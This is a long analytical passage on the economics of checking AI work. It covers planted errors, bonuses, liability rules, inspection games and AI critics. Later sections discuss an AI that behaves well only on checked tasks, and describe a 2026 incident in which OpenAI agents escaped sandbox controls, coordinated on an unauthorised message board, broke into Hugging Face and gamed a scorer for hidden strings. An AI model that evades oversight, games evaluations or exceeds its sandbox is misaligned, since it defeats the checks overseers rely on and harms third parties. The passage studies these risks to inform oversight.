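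The planted errors must require the same kind of checking as real ones. If the firm only swaps digits, an analyst can earn every bonus by comparing figures with the accounts and still miss a loan that the AI left out. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI really made and people later corrected. Those errors are natural, but the firm needs a stock of them, and a new model may make different ones. Altering fresh answers is easier on a large scale, but the errors can be too obvious or, in a numerical estimate, so small that a careful checker reasonably accepts them.

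Checkers may also learn to recognise planted errors. Suppose they spot half of them on sight and correct every one they spot. Each remaining brief then has only a 2.6% chance of containing a planted error, so they reduce their effort on it from 0.5 to 0.26. The firm would see them catch 63% of planted errors, up from 50%, but their catch rate for real errors would fall to 26%. The expected bonus would rise from 0.25 to 0.31, and the firm would not know that it was getting less checking.

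Yin and colleagues acknowledge this risk and show that checkers still make some effort as long as they can't identify planted tasks perfectly. But their model leaves out false alarms. A bonus paid only for corrected errors gives checkers no reason to leave correct work alone, so a firm would also need to test how often they reject it.

The tests of the scheme so far are simulations. Yin and colleagues combined planted errors with a method for choosing which items people should label, and used the combination to estimate approval of political messages from survey data. It cost about 80% less than three alternatives for the same precision, and about 70% less on protein data. It still did better when the simulated workers responded to bonuses only 25% to 75% as strongly as the designers assumed. But the workers were software that followed the effort formula, so the results don't show how people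 would respond.

### A bonus for solving the task alone

Holstein and colleagues tested a different payment on people, their proposed bonus for solving a task correctly without accepting the AI's answer. They show that a bonus of

θ = λ / P_H

for each correct solo answer cancels the allowance for effort in the accept-or-solve rule. Here λ is the effort of solving and P_H the chance of being right alone. For the analyst, who needs 90 minutes and gets 98% of briefs right, the bonus would be about 92 minutes' pay. The analyst would then accept only an AI that gets at least 98% right. The firm may not want this, since having the analyst replace a 97% accurate AI would take 90 minutes per brief and save an average of six.

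In their experiment, 180 Americans recruited on Prolific had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and a rough level of confidence, and chose whether to accept the answer or classify the image themselves. If they chose to classify it, the AI's answer disappeared. On a third of the images, people were usually right and the AI was wrong. On another third, the reverse was true, and on the rest, people and the AI did about equally well.

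Each of the three groups had 60 people, who could each earn at most £1.80 on top of a fixed payment. The baseline group earned 6p per correct answer. The static-bonus group earned 3p per correct answer, plus another 3p if they had solved the image themselves. The dynamic-bonus group earned 3p per correct answer, plus 6p for solving the image themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
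|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted it where people do better than the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accepted it where the AI does better than people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people do better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| "Solved" answers that matched the AI's | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
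| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The second row is the closest measure of overreliance, and it fell by about a third under the static bonus and two fifths under the dynamic one. The first row overstates the change because the overall averages give more weight to people whose choices varied little, including those who almost always solved the images themselves. Simple averages over the three kinds of image give about 48%, 21% and 33%. The drop is still large, but much of it was on images where people should have accepted the AI's answer.

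The static bonus also encouraged gaming. Participants could look at the AI's answer, click "solve" and choose the same answer to collect the extra 3p. One wrote that when they were fairly sure and the AI agreed, "I would go ahead and take the additional bonus payment". The static group completed the most images despite solving nearly all of them, which suggests that many of those solutions took little thought. The 45.4% in the table also includes honest solutions, because people who solve an easy image themselves will usually give the same answer as the AI. The bonus had the same weakness as pay for correct briefs, because a correct answer doesn't show that anyone did the work.

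The dynamic bonus directed effort better. Participants accepted the AI's answer on 10% of the images that carried a bonus and 45% of the rest. But they reported a higher mental load and completed fewer images. Multiplying the average number of images by average accuracy gives about 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 in the baseline group and 17.0 in the static-bonus group. The dynamic bonus therefore makes sense only if avoiding wrong answers matters more than completing more images.

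The accuracy gains are also uncertain. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point rise under the dynamic bonus as highly significant, but it is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 60 people per group, differences that small easily arise by chance. Their statistical test seems to treat the weights assigned to participants as extra people. On images where people do better than the AI, accuracy rose by more than seven points, but that is still only a quarter of a standard deviation, which an ordinary test on groups this size would not distinguish from chance.

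A firm using the dynamic bonus would also need an AI whose confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. In Ahuja's tests on financial documents, the AI's confidence in its summaries of long filings was almost useless for predicting errors. A bonus based on that confidence would often reward people for redoing correct work and give them no extra reason to question the errors.

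## Private and social value of checking

An analyst who bears only part of the loss from an error has too little reason to look for it. Suppose an error in the brief wastes 600 minutes in total, but only 60 of them are the analyst's. With a mean search time of five minutes and a ten-minute repair, the analyst's break-even error rate in the search model is 5/50, or 10%. When everyone's time is counted, the rate is 5/590, or 0.85%.

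If 5% of briefs contain an error, the analyst sends them all unchecked, and the errors waste an average of 30 minutes per brief. Checking each brief for about nine minutes would cut the total to 14.4 minutes. But the analyst bears only three of those 30 minutes, so a nine-minute check isn't worth it to the analyst.

| AI's error rate | Checking time the analyst chooses (minutes) | Best checking time for everyone (minutes) | Total cost per brief with the analyst's choice (minutes) | Total cost per brief with the best choice (minutes) |
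|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.5 | 17.8 | 67.5 | 25.8 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 15.8 | 64.5 | 22.8 |
| 10% | 0 | 12.3 | 60.0 | 18.3 |
| 5% | 0 | 8.9 | 30.0 | 14.4 |
| 2% | 0 | 4.3 | 12.0 | 9.5 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 5.9 |

This analyst knows the true error rate but behaves exactly like someone who counts the whole loss and underestimates the error rate by a factor of 11.8 (590/50). Better information about the AI would therefore change nothing. A more accurate AI would help, because the gap between the two total costs shrinks from 42 minutes at a 10% error rate to 2.5 minutes at 2%, as long as the work and the stakes stay the same.

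### When AI makes a worker less valuable

In the model of Huang and colleagues, the worker chooses what share of tasks to delegate and whether to accept, check or ignore the AI's answers. The worker's institution, such as a hospital or a bank, has more at stake in the result than the worker does, and gives less weight to the worker's effort.

In their main example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which gives the worker's effort 30% of the weight the worker does. The success rates are again 75% for the worker alone and 65% for the AI. A worker who is poor at spotting errors needs two units of effort to do a task alone. Accepting the AI's answers unchecked lowers the success rate by ten points, so the worker loses 1.4 units from worse results but saves two units of effort, and therefore accepts everything. The institution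 loses 2.6 units from the worse results and gains 0.6 from the saved effort. The worker's value to it falls from 6.9 units per task to 4.9, below the example's minimum of 6.4 for a qualified worker.

This worker is unbiased and knows how accurate the AI is. By the worker's own estimate, access to the AI can never do harm, because the worker can still work alone. Access could still harm the institution, because the worker decides whether to use the AI.

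In the model, a tiny change in ability can also make a worker switch from doing every task alone to delegating all of them. Delegating half of the tasks gives the worker a payoff halfway between delegating none and delegating all, so a mixture never beats the better of the two extremes.

For example, a worker who needs 1.25 units of effort per task and is just below the tipping point in checking ability does every task alone and succeeds 75% of the time. If they become 4% better at checking, they delegate every task to the AI, catch about 23% of its errors and succeed 71% of the time. The worker is slightly better off, but their value to the institution drops from 7.1 units to 6.3. The institution gains from the delegation only if the worker's checking ability reaches about 1.5 times the tipping point.

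A better AI can have the same effect. Suppose a worker checks poorly and needs one unit of effort per task. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, the worker works alone, because delegating would make the results worse by 1.4 units, more than the effort it saves. If the AI improves to 70%, the loss from delegating is only 0.7 units, so the worker delegates. The success rate then falls from 75% to 70%, and the worker's value to the institution falls from 7.2 units to 6.2.

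Some changes in the model are gradual. A worker who already accepts everything starts with light checks and increases them as their checking improves. Huang and colleagues also added a small cost that rises with the share of work delegated. Some workers then delegated only part of their tasks and the switches became smoother, but some workers still became less valuable.

An illustration of the model uses the records of one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without an AI. The clinician alone agreed with the experts on all 14 possible conditions in 17 cases, the AI alone in 14, and the clinician with the AI in 15. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI. These results are consistent with the AI making the clinician faster but slightly less accurate, though a difference of two cases could easily be chance. Fitted to these figures, the model implies that the clinician would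 choose to work alone.

### Relying on a colleague's check

People can also check too little when several of them could do it. Suppose a colleague will check the brief after the analyst and catch 80% of any remaining errors. An error the analyst finds would then have caused a loss only one time in five, so the analyst's break-even error rate rises fivefold, from 0.85% to 4.2%, even if the analyst counts the whole 600-minute loss.

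Relying on the colleague does no harm if each person knows how long the other checks, both count the whole loss, and they miss errors independently. Their checking times then add up to the 12.3 minutes that one careful analyst would spend at a 10% error rate, however they divide the work.

Analysts check too little when each overestimates how many errors the other catches. Suppose 4% of briefs contain an error and two analysts each assume that the other catches 80% of them. Each concludes that only 0.8% of briefs would go out with an error, just below the break-even rate for checking, so neither checks. The briefs go out with 40 errors per thousand instead of 8.5. At a 10% error rate, each analyst checks for 4.3 minutes, and about 18 errors per thousand get through.

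When many people use the same brief, they can spend too much time checking it in total even though each person checks too little. Suppose ten people use a brief, and an error wastes 60 minutes for each of them. At a 5% error rate, none of them has a reason to check it. At 20%, each reader checks their own copy for 3.5 minutes. Together they spend 35 minutes, more than twice the 15.8 minutes that would be best if one person checked for everyone. Each reader still has a 10% chance of relying on a faulty figure because each check was short. The total loss, including repairs, is about 105 minutes, compared with 23 if one person checks properly and passes on the corrected brief.

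### What one check teaches other people

A check also provides information about the AI that other users could use without checking for themselves. In the earlier example of an unfamiliar AI that may be bad, an analyst with only four briefs to do gains slightly too little from checking the first to make it worthwhile, and therefore sends it unchecked.

But 25 such analysts using the same AI have 100 briefs between them. If the first to check a brief tells the others the result, the expected total cost for all 100 briefs falls by 44 minutes. A shared trial of 17 briefs, the best of the plans compared earlier, lowers it by 271 minutes. If the analysts each decide alone, none of them checks anything, even though each bears the full cost of their own errors.

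A firm can have one person test the AI and share the results with colleagues. Separate firms have less reason to cooperate, because a company that publishes its test results also helps its competitors. The AI's developer could test once for all its customers, but the customers would need some reason to believe its figures.

### Evidence that checking passes to the recipient

Senders have an incentive to leave the checking to whoever receives the work, and AI may make it harder for recipients to notice when senders do this. *LLM verification* (2025), by the economist Tom Cunningham, offers a simple model in which readers see a mixture of a document's quality and its polish. Polish used to be a good sign of quality because the two usually went together. If AI makes polish easy for everyone to produce, it becomes weaker evidence of quality, so readers have to check the document or rely more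 on the author's reputation.

The evidence that senders leave checking to recipients is mostly indirect. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, cite Ethan Mollick's account of "secret cyborgs", employees who use AI heavily without telling their managers. A manager who doesn't know that an AI did the work can't take that into account when deciding how closely to check it. Murray writes in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an MIT Sloan article about that paper, that people who review AI-written code line by line are struggling to keep up, and that the code often ships anyway. The surge in Japanese patent applications that Naito describes may be another case, since applicants save drafting time while the patent office has more to examine.

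None of this measures how much time recipients spend on errors that the sender could have caught. Surveys can ask directly, but recipients may blame AI for careless work that a person wrote. Surveys by companies that sell training or review software deserve particular caution, because those companies benefit from alarming results. A firm's code review records would be better evidence if they showed how long each review took and how many errors reviewers found, before and after programmers began using AI.

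### Making errors cost the checker more, or checks cost less

An employer, a contract or the law can make the checker bear more of the loss, or better tools can make errors easier to find. The next table compares these remedies for briefs with a 5% error rate, where the analyst initially bears 60 minutes of the 600-minute loss.

| Remedy | Checking time the analyst chooses (minutes) | Escaped errors per 1,000 briefs | Total cost per brief (minutes) |
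|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 30.0 |
| Analyst bears half of the loss | 5.3 | 17 | 16.0 |
| Analyst bears the whole loss | 8.9 | 8.5 | 14.4 |
| Errors take one minute to find instead of five | 0.9 | 20 | 13.2 |
| Whole loss and one minute | 3.4 | 1.7 | 4.9 |

Making the analyst bear half of the loss saves about nine tenths as much as full responsibility would. Making errors five times faster to find saves slightly more than full responsibility and avoids disputes about who was to blame, although more errors get through.

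Huang and colleagues consider paying workers directly for checking, where the employer can observe it. In their example, when a payment covers a fifth of the effort of checking, more workers check and fewer become less valuable because of AI. They also find that if both kinds of training cost the same per unit of improvement, bringing a worker up to the required standard usually costs less by training them to check better than by training them to do the task faster.

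Senders could also attach evidence that makes the work easier to check. Cunningham predicts that documents will come with a checklist in which several AI models assess properties such as accurate facts and consistent logic. He suggests asking an AI for both an answer and a way to verify it, as programmers do when they ask for a program and its tests.

If such evidence cut the search time to one minute for the ten readers in the earlier example, their total loss at a 20% error rate would fall from 105 minutes to 53. But this works only if the readers can check the evidence. Ticks from models that share the author's blind spots would mostly give them a reason to stop looking. Cunningham also points out that checking whether code passes a particular test takes little work, but checking whether it does everything its specification requires takes a lot.

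### Whether the user or the developer should pay

Developers can also prevent errors by making the AI more accurate. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, ask whether the law should make the AI's user or its developer pay for the harm. In their model, an expert such as a doctor chooses between a safe option and a risky one, such as surgery, that may harm a patient. An AI recommends one of them, but sometimes the recommendation is a hallucination, which the model treats as a coin toss between the two options. The expert can pay for a check that exposes some hallucinations.

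If the expert is liable, they take the whole harm into account and check exactly as much as is best for everyone. But the developer then has no reason to improve the AI, because customers can't see how much it has spent on accuracy, so it can't charge them more. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the expert may stop checking because the developer will pay for the harm.

De Chiara and colleagues graph one case in which surgery is worth 4 units to the expert but has a 30% chance of causing 20 units of harm to the patient and 4 to the expert's reputation. A check costs 0.2 units and exposes 80% of hallucinations. The results below come from applying their formulas to these numbers and to their assumed cost of improving the AI. The total value counts everyone's gains and losses.

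| How often the AI is right before any new investment | Does the expert check when liable? | Total value if the expert is liable | How often the AI is right if the developer is liable | Total value if the developer is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Yes | 1.12 | 82% | 0.99 |
| 80% | Yes | 1.43 | 86% | 1.38 |
| 90% | Yes | 2.04 | 95% | 2.19 |
| 95% | No | 2.36 | 99% | 2.60 |

With these numbers, the expert never checks if the developer is liable. Making the expert liable gives the better total as long as the AI is right less than about 83% of the time. Above that, the developer's investment is worth more than the expert's checks, so the best rule can change as the technology improves. De Chiara and colleagues prove that, in general, making the user liable can be better only if it leads the user to check.

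The conclusion depends on customers being unable to observe the AI's accuracy. If they could, the developer could charge for accuracy, and making the expert liable would produce both the best investment in accuracy and the best checking. Trustworthy public tests of error rates would therefore make user liability work better, and would also save users from running their own trials.

A liable developer can also rely too much on the checker. If it expects the expert to catch 80% of hallucinations, preventing one saves it only a fifth as much in damages as it would without the expert. Similarly, the analyst gains less from finding errors when a colleague checks next. De Chiara and colleagues show that better human checking can therefore leave the AI less accurate than it should be.

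Some liability rules produce too much checking, because experts who can escape liability by showing that they checked may check only to protect themselves. Suppose a decision is worthwhile whatever the check finds, and it has a 2% chance of causing harm equal to 6,000 lost minutes. A check that exposes 80% of hallucinations still moves an average of 24 minutes of liability to the developer, so the expert will spend five minutes on it even though it doesn't change the decision. A check that exposes only 20% moves 96 minutes, because it seldom finds anything that would leave the expert responsible, so the rule can favor worse checks.

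Making the developer liable without conditions can also cause excessive checking when experts care a great deal about their reputations. They may then use and check an AI so inaccurate that it would be better to ignore it. All these results come from theory. De Chiara and colleagues assume that there is only one developer and that whoever is liable can pay in full, and they note that it may be hard to prove in court that someone checked.

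### Checking capacity as the scarce input

Catalini and colleagues expect a shortage of checking to shape the whole economy. In their model, AI does tasks ever more cheaply as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of checking the results depends on how long the truth takes to emerge and on the checker's experience and pay. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn whether backing a company was a mistake. As AI takes on more tasks than people can afford to check, the human capacity to check limits how much useful work AI can do.

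A firm skips a check when checking would cost more than the firm itself would lose from a failure, even if others would bear the rest of the harm. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting faulty work a "Trojan Horse" because it passes automated tests and meets targets but doesn't do what people wanted. They expect these hidden losses to build up and then appear suddenly.

Two of the model's assumptions make the shortage look more certain than it is. First, when a check becomes measurable, as with a software test, the model counts it as work for machines rather than as checking, so the checking that remains needs people by definition. Second, the model assigns no value to unchecked work, however accurate. In the search model, by contrast, accepting very accurate work unchecked is the best choice.

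More AI output can make checking scarcer, but only up to a limit. Suppose an analyst can spend 100 minutes a day checking briefs, and 5% of them contain an error. If 11 briefs arrive, the analyst can check each one for about as long as is worthwhile. If 50 arrive, each gets two minutes, and an extra minute of checking would save about four minutes. But even with thousands of briefs, an extra minute can't save more than 5.9 minutes, or 1.2 if only 1% of briefs contain an error. Checking stays scarce and valuable only if errors remain harmful, common or hard to find. Catalini and colleagues expect that to happen as AI takes on longer tasks with higher stakes, so their conclusion depends more on that forecast than on the amount of work AI produces.

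The cost of checking also affects how much the extra output is worth. Cunningham describes someone who can pay to learn the true value of each of several ideas before picking one. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and checking an idea costs 0.18, having ten ideas instead of one raises the expected gain from 0.32 to 0.40. If checking costs 0.02, the gain rises from 0.48 to 0.79, so the lower cost makes the extra ideas about four times as valuable.

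Catalini and colleagues also worry about where future checkers will come from. People learn to judge work by doing it. A firm that gives its entry-level work to AI saves wages, but other employers bear part of the loss of trained people. Catalini and colleagues cite a study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. The decline fits their argument, but it doesn't show that fewer people are learning to check. They suggest that practice on AI-generated simulations could replace some of the lost experience.

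A checker's corrections can also become training data that improves the AI for everyone but makes the checker's own skill less scarce, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Codifier's Curse". This is another reason why checking may be worth more to society than to the checker.

Their proposals for governments include liability rules that make firms pay for rare disasters, public funding for checking tools and trusted data, standard incident reports, and records of what AI agents did. The reports and records would help users learn from one another's failures. They might also make accuracy easier to observe. In the model of De Chiara and colleagues, observable accuracy lets user liability work without weakening the developer's incentive to improve the AI. Catalini told Murray that rules limiting AI to assisting people are unlikely to survive competition.

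## Checking highly capable systems

Checking an AI less as it improves makes sense if its errors are accidental, no single error would be disastrous, and the checker can recognise errors. All three conditions may fail for a very capable AI that acts on its own.

### Failures that are rare and very costly

Suppose an AI agent fails once in 10,000 tasks, and each failure wastes a million minutes, about eight years of one person's full-time work. Accepting its work unchecked then loses an average of 100 minutes per task, so a perfect ten-minute check saves ten times as much time as it takes. A ten-minute check that catches only one failure in ten breaks even.

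At these stakes the break-even error rate is about 1 in 100,000, and no ordinary record can show that an AI is that reliable. After 20,000 checks that found no errors, an analyst who started with no idea of the failure rate would estimate it at about 1 in 20,000. At that rate, a check still saves on average five times as much time as it takes. By the rule of three, an analyst would need about 300,000 checks without an error to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. Those checks would take three million minutes, which is three times the time one failure wastes.

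If the check catches 70% of failures and rejects 5% of sound work, only about one rejection in 700 is a real failure. Spending an hour on each rejection is still worthwhile, because the expected loss averages about 1,400 minutes per rejection. But the reviewer will spend some 700 hours on false alarms for every failure they find, and few people would stay alert that long.

How much time a failure wastes can be as hard to learn as how often failures happen. Suppose 99% of failures waste 1,000 minutes and the other 1% waste 100 million. The average is again about a million minutes, but someone who has seen 20 failures has an 82% chance of having seen only 1,000-minute failures. Someone who had seen only those would put the break-even failure rate at about 1% and stop checking an AI that fails once in 10,000 tasks.

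### When the AI might fail on purpose

Counting clean checks also assumes that the AI works the same way whether or not someone checks. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI works properly on the tasks someone checks and breaks the rules on the rest. Such an AI passes every check, as a reliable one would, so after 300,000 clean checks the chance is still 10%. Clean checks are evidence about unchecked tasks only if the AI can't tell which tasks someone will check.

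The inspection game is a model of this conflict. One side can break a rule, and the other can pay to look. Let g be what the AI gains from a violation that nobody sees and L what it loses from one that the overseer catches. Obeying the rule brings nothing either way. If the overseer checks a share y of tasks and never misses a violation, breaking the rule brings (1 − y)g − yL on average. This is zero when

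y = g / (g + L).

Suppose an AI gains one unit from a violation that goes unseen and loses nine from one that is caught. The overseer then has to check one task in ten, because the AI can expect to gain from violations below that rate and lose from them above it. The AI's past behavior doesn't affect the rate, since these checks work by changing what the AI does next.

Checking is worthwhile for the overseer only if the share of tasks with a violation is above k/(c − R), the same break-even error rate q* as before. If violations are rarer than that, the overseer stops checking, and the AI then gains by breaking the rules. If they are more common, the overseer checks everything, and the AI no longer gains. The only balance is a mixed equilibrium, in which the overseer checks a share g/(g + L) of tasks and the AI violates the rules on a share q*. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central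 Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) derives the same pair of rates for police and citizens.

The table applies the game to the analyst's brief, where a violation wastes 600 minutes and a check takes ten.

| Overseer's policy | What a caught violation loses, if an unseen one gains 1 | Briefs checked | Briefs with a violation | Total cost per brief (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
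| Decides brief by brief | 9 | 10% | 1.7% | 10.2 |
| Decides brief by brief | 99 | 1% | 1.7% | 10.2 |
| Commits in advance | 9 | Just over 10% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Commits in advance | 99 | Just over 1% | 0% | 0.1 |

When the overseer decides brief by brief whether to check, a much heavier penalty leaves the number of violations unchanged, because the overseer responds by checking less. Ishikawa and Fontanari call this the game's central paradox and argue that it depends on perfectly rational players. In their simulations, people copy whoever is doing better, and the rates of crime and inspection cycle around the equilibrium instead of settling there, until chance eliminates one kind of behaviour. Both high and very light penalties then suppress crime, which is most likely at penalties in between. With very few inspectors, the size of the penalty does not matter. These results come from simulations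 of small groups whose members imitate one another, so they are at best a loose guide to many copies of one AI.

Committing to a checking rate in advance works much better. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats an inspector who announces a strategy and sticks to it as the leader in the game. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows that when such an inspector has a limited number of inspections, the other side obeys for as long as any remain. For the brief, the commitment cuts the cost about tenfold, but the overseer must keep paying for checks that find nothing. A firm that reduces its checks because of the clean record returns to the results in the top half of the table.

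If checks catch only a share s of violations, the overseer has to check g/(s(g + L)) of tasks. A check that catches 70% of violations therefore raises the required share from one in ten tasks to one in seven. If the catch rate in that example is below 10%, even checking every task does not deter violations.

### What an AI could gain or lose

For a speeding driver, g is the time saved and L comes from the fine, but it is less obvious what they would be for an AI. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines them through training. In its model, one AI answers questions and another decides whether to audit the answers. The paper counts the first AI as having an incentive to do something only if the training signal makes it more likely to do it, whether or not it thinks about rewards. The gain g is how strongly training reinforces a persuasive wrong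 answer, and the loss L comes from the penalty when an audit exposes one. The resulting equation for the audit rate has the same form as the inspection formula.

On this reading, the formula describes how a developer's checks affect what the model learns. If the developer checks less than a fraction g/(g + L) of the answers during training, the average training signal makes violations more likely, and if it checks more, less likely. The formula doesn't predict whether this effect carries over to new situations.

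The formula is less useful after training. If a model's weights no longer change, catching a violation does not train it to behave differently, so spot checks can help a customer find and repair damage but cannot deter violations. They could, however, deter an AI that plans ahead and takes into account that people may stop or retrain it. For such a system, g and L would depend on goals that nobody can observe directly, so the overseer could not calculate a safe checking rate. The practical advice is still to check at random and not to lower the rate because of a good record.

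### Work the checker can't judge

As tasks get harder for the checker, the mean search time κ rises. The next table shows the effect in the search model for briefs with a 10% error rate.

| Mean search time (minutes) | Best checking time (minutes) | Share of errors caught | Escaped errors per 1,000 briefs | Total cost per brief (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.3 | 92% | 8.5 | 18.3 |
| 20 | 21.6 | 66% | 34 | 42.6 |
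| 40 | 15.5 | 32% | 68 | 56.6 |
| 60 | 0 | 0% | 100 | 60.0 |

As an AI's work gets harder to check, the time spent checking it rises at first, then falls to zero because reviewers have little chance of finding errors. A manager who sees only that reviews are getting shorter can't tell whether the AI has become too good to need checking or its work has become too hard to check.

Checkers may miss some errors however long they look. In the example with million-minute failures, suppose the overseer can recognise only a fifth of them. The ten-minute check is still worthwhile because it saves 20 minutes on average, but it leaves an expected loss of 80 minutes per task. Adding the ten minutes spent checking, the firm should not give the AI a task worth less than 90 minutes to it. The break-even rule compares checking only with accepting the answer unchecked, so a firm that follows it may check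 an answer when the remaining risk is too high to use the AI at all.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things an overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to reduce the risk. Better pay may improve an overseer's intentions, and shorter shifts may help with self-control, but neither supplies the knowledge. Sterz and colleagues don't require perfect knowledge, and someone who can't follow an agent's code may still know enough to stop it from deleting a database.

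### Using AI to check AI

AI can also reduce the work of checking. A critique model reads the work and points to suspected errors, so a person needs to examine only those places. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and the judge has to settle only the points they disagree on. For a machine-checked proof, the AI writes its argument in a formal language, and a simple program tests every step.

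If a critic cuts the mean search time for a difficult brief from 60 minutes to six, the total cost at a 10% error rate falls from 60 minutes to about 21, and escaped errors fall from 100 per thousand to ten. But if the critic shares the first model's blind spots and gives no lead on 40% of the errors, those errors remain as hard to find as before, and the total cost is about 41 minutes. Critics from the leading companies may well have this problem, because the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested often made the same mistakes.

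Agarwal, Lin and colleagues trained a small open coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, together with a second copy that acted as its critic. The first copy wrote a program or declined to answer, and the critic either accepted the program or wrote a test that it expected the program to fail. During training, an algorithm kept switching between eight sets of rewards for the two copies. The share of wrong programs on held-out problems fell from 62% to 29%, but stayed at about 60% when the rewards were fixed or the first copy trained alone.

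On 400 further problems, 57% of the answers were wrong programs, compared with 84% after training with a simple fixed reward. The model also declined more often and solved fewer problems than the fixed-reward model. This tradeoff is worthwhile only where a wrong program does much more harm than no program. The researchers ran each version once, and they mainly measured how the critic changed the first model's work, not whether a critic helps people find errors. They used real test cases to identify wrong programs. Without such tests, a debate or a human judge would have to identify them, which the researchers did not try.

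Agarwal, Lin and colleagues also warn that an auditor can become less vigilant as the AI it checks improves. When penalties deter wrong answers, the auditor has few errors to find, so training reinforces auditing less. They add that the two AI systems might collude, and that several critics may leave the work to one another or copy one another's false alarms, as human colleagues do.

Naito objects that a fallible AI checker itself needs checking, so a person who approves work just because the checker approved it has reviewed nothing. The objection is too strong for ordinary work, where a known catch rate and false-alarm rate are enough to decide whether a check is worthwhile. It is more convincing for rare failures, because there are too few real ones to measure the catch rate, and planted ones may not resemble them.

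A machine-checked proof avoids shared errors, because the program that tests the steps does not work like a language model. A person then has to check only that the formal claim matches what they wanted to know, rather than every step of a long argument. Most work, including the analyst's brief, has no formal claim to check.

### People who oversee agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on automation, applies it to AI agents, and argues that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight needs. The user wants the result but also has to guard against the agent's mistakes. Plans, reasoning, tool calls and output arrive faster than anyone can read them, and approval requests come so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable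 guide to what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

Some of these shortcuts are a sensible use of limited time. The more serious claim is that people who rely on agents lose the skill to judge the agents' work. Suppose an analyst who no longer reads company accounts needs 20 minutes on average to find an error instead of five. By the table above, the total cost per brief rises from 18 minutes to 43. Writing one brief in twenty by hand would add only about four minutes per brief on average, so it is worthwhile if it preserves the skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular exercises of this kind, but their evidence on agents is still thin. It includes users' own reports and early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, which is a very different task from catching an agent's errors.

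Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring the overseers, either by tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same or by planting errors to see if they are caught. Planted errors are the better test, because a calibrated checker would also spend less time reviewing a better agent. They acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may use the data for other purposes.

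Careless approval can also make the agent worse. If the developer trains on users' approvals as a sign of good work, the agent learns to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. In the inspection formula, this is training with too few checks. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

People who approve individual actions are also badly placed to notice rare failures. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes them from people who watch results over many tasks and can redesign or retrain the system. It warns that badly designed oversight can make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

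### Harm outside the task: the Hugging Face incident

All the cost-benefit models so far treat an error as something wrong in the answer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents caused harm that checking their answers would not have revealed. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got past these controls and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

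*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR with Redwood Research, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents worked out the hidden strings within hours, without solving the tasks. A reviewer who compared each answer with the key would have marked it correct, so this check had a catch rate of zero for the harm that mattered. The agents kept going because they expected the scorer to also examine how they had obtained the strings. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method.

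Expecting to be checked thus changed what the agents did, which suggests that something like g and L can apply to AI. But it did not deter them from cheating. They put effort into making the cheating look legitimate. The simple inspection game leaves out this possibility, but Avenhaus and colleagues include it by letting the inspected side manipulate the data. The agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

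Checks on the agents' conduct might have caught the problem. OpenAI already used AI monitors to read its models' written reasoning during much of their training, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. METR did not examine the safeguards, so this estimate rests on OpenAI's own retrospective test. OpenAI also improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation, so the estimate may be too optimistic.

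Such monitoring can be worthwhile even if incidents are very rare. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If an incident like this wastes a million minutes and happens once in 50,000 runs, monitoring saves time overall as long as it takes less than 20 minutes per run. OpenAI could also have watched some tasks more closely than others. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

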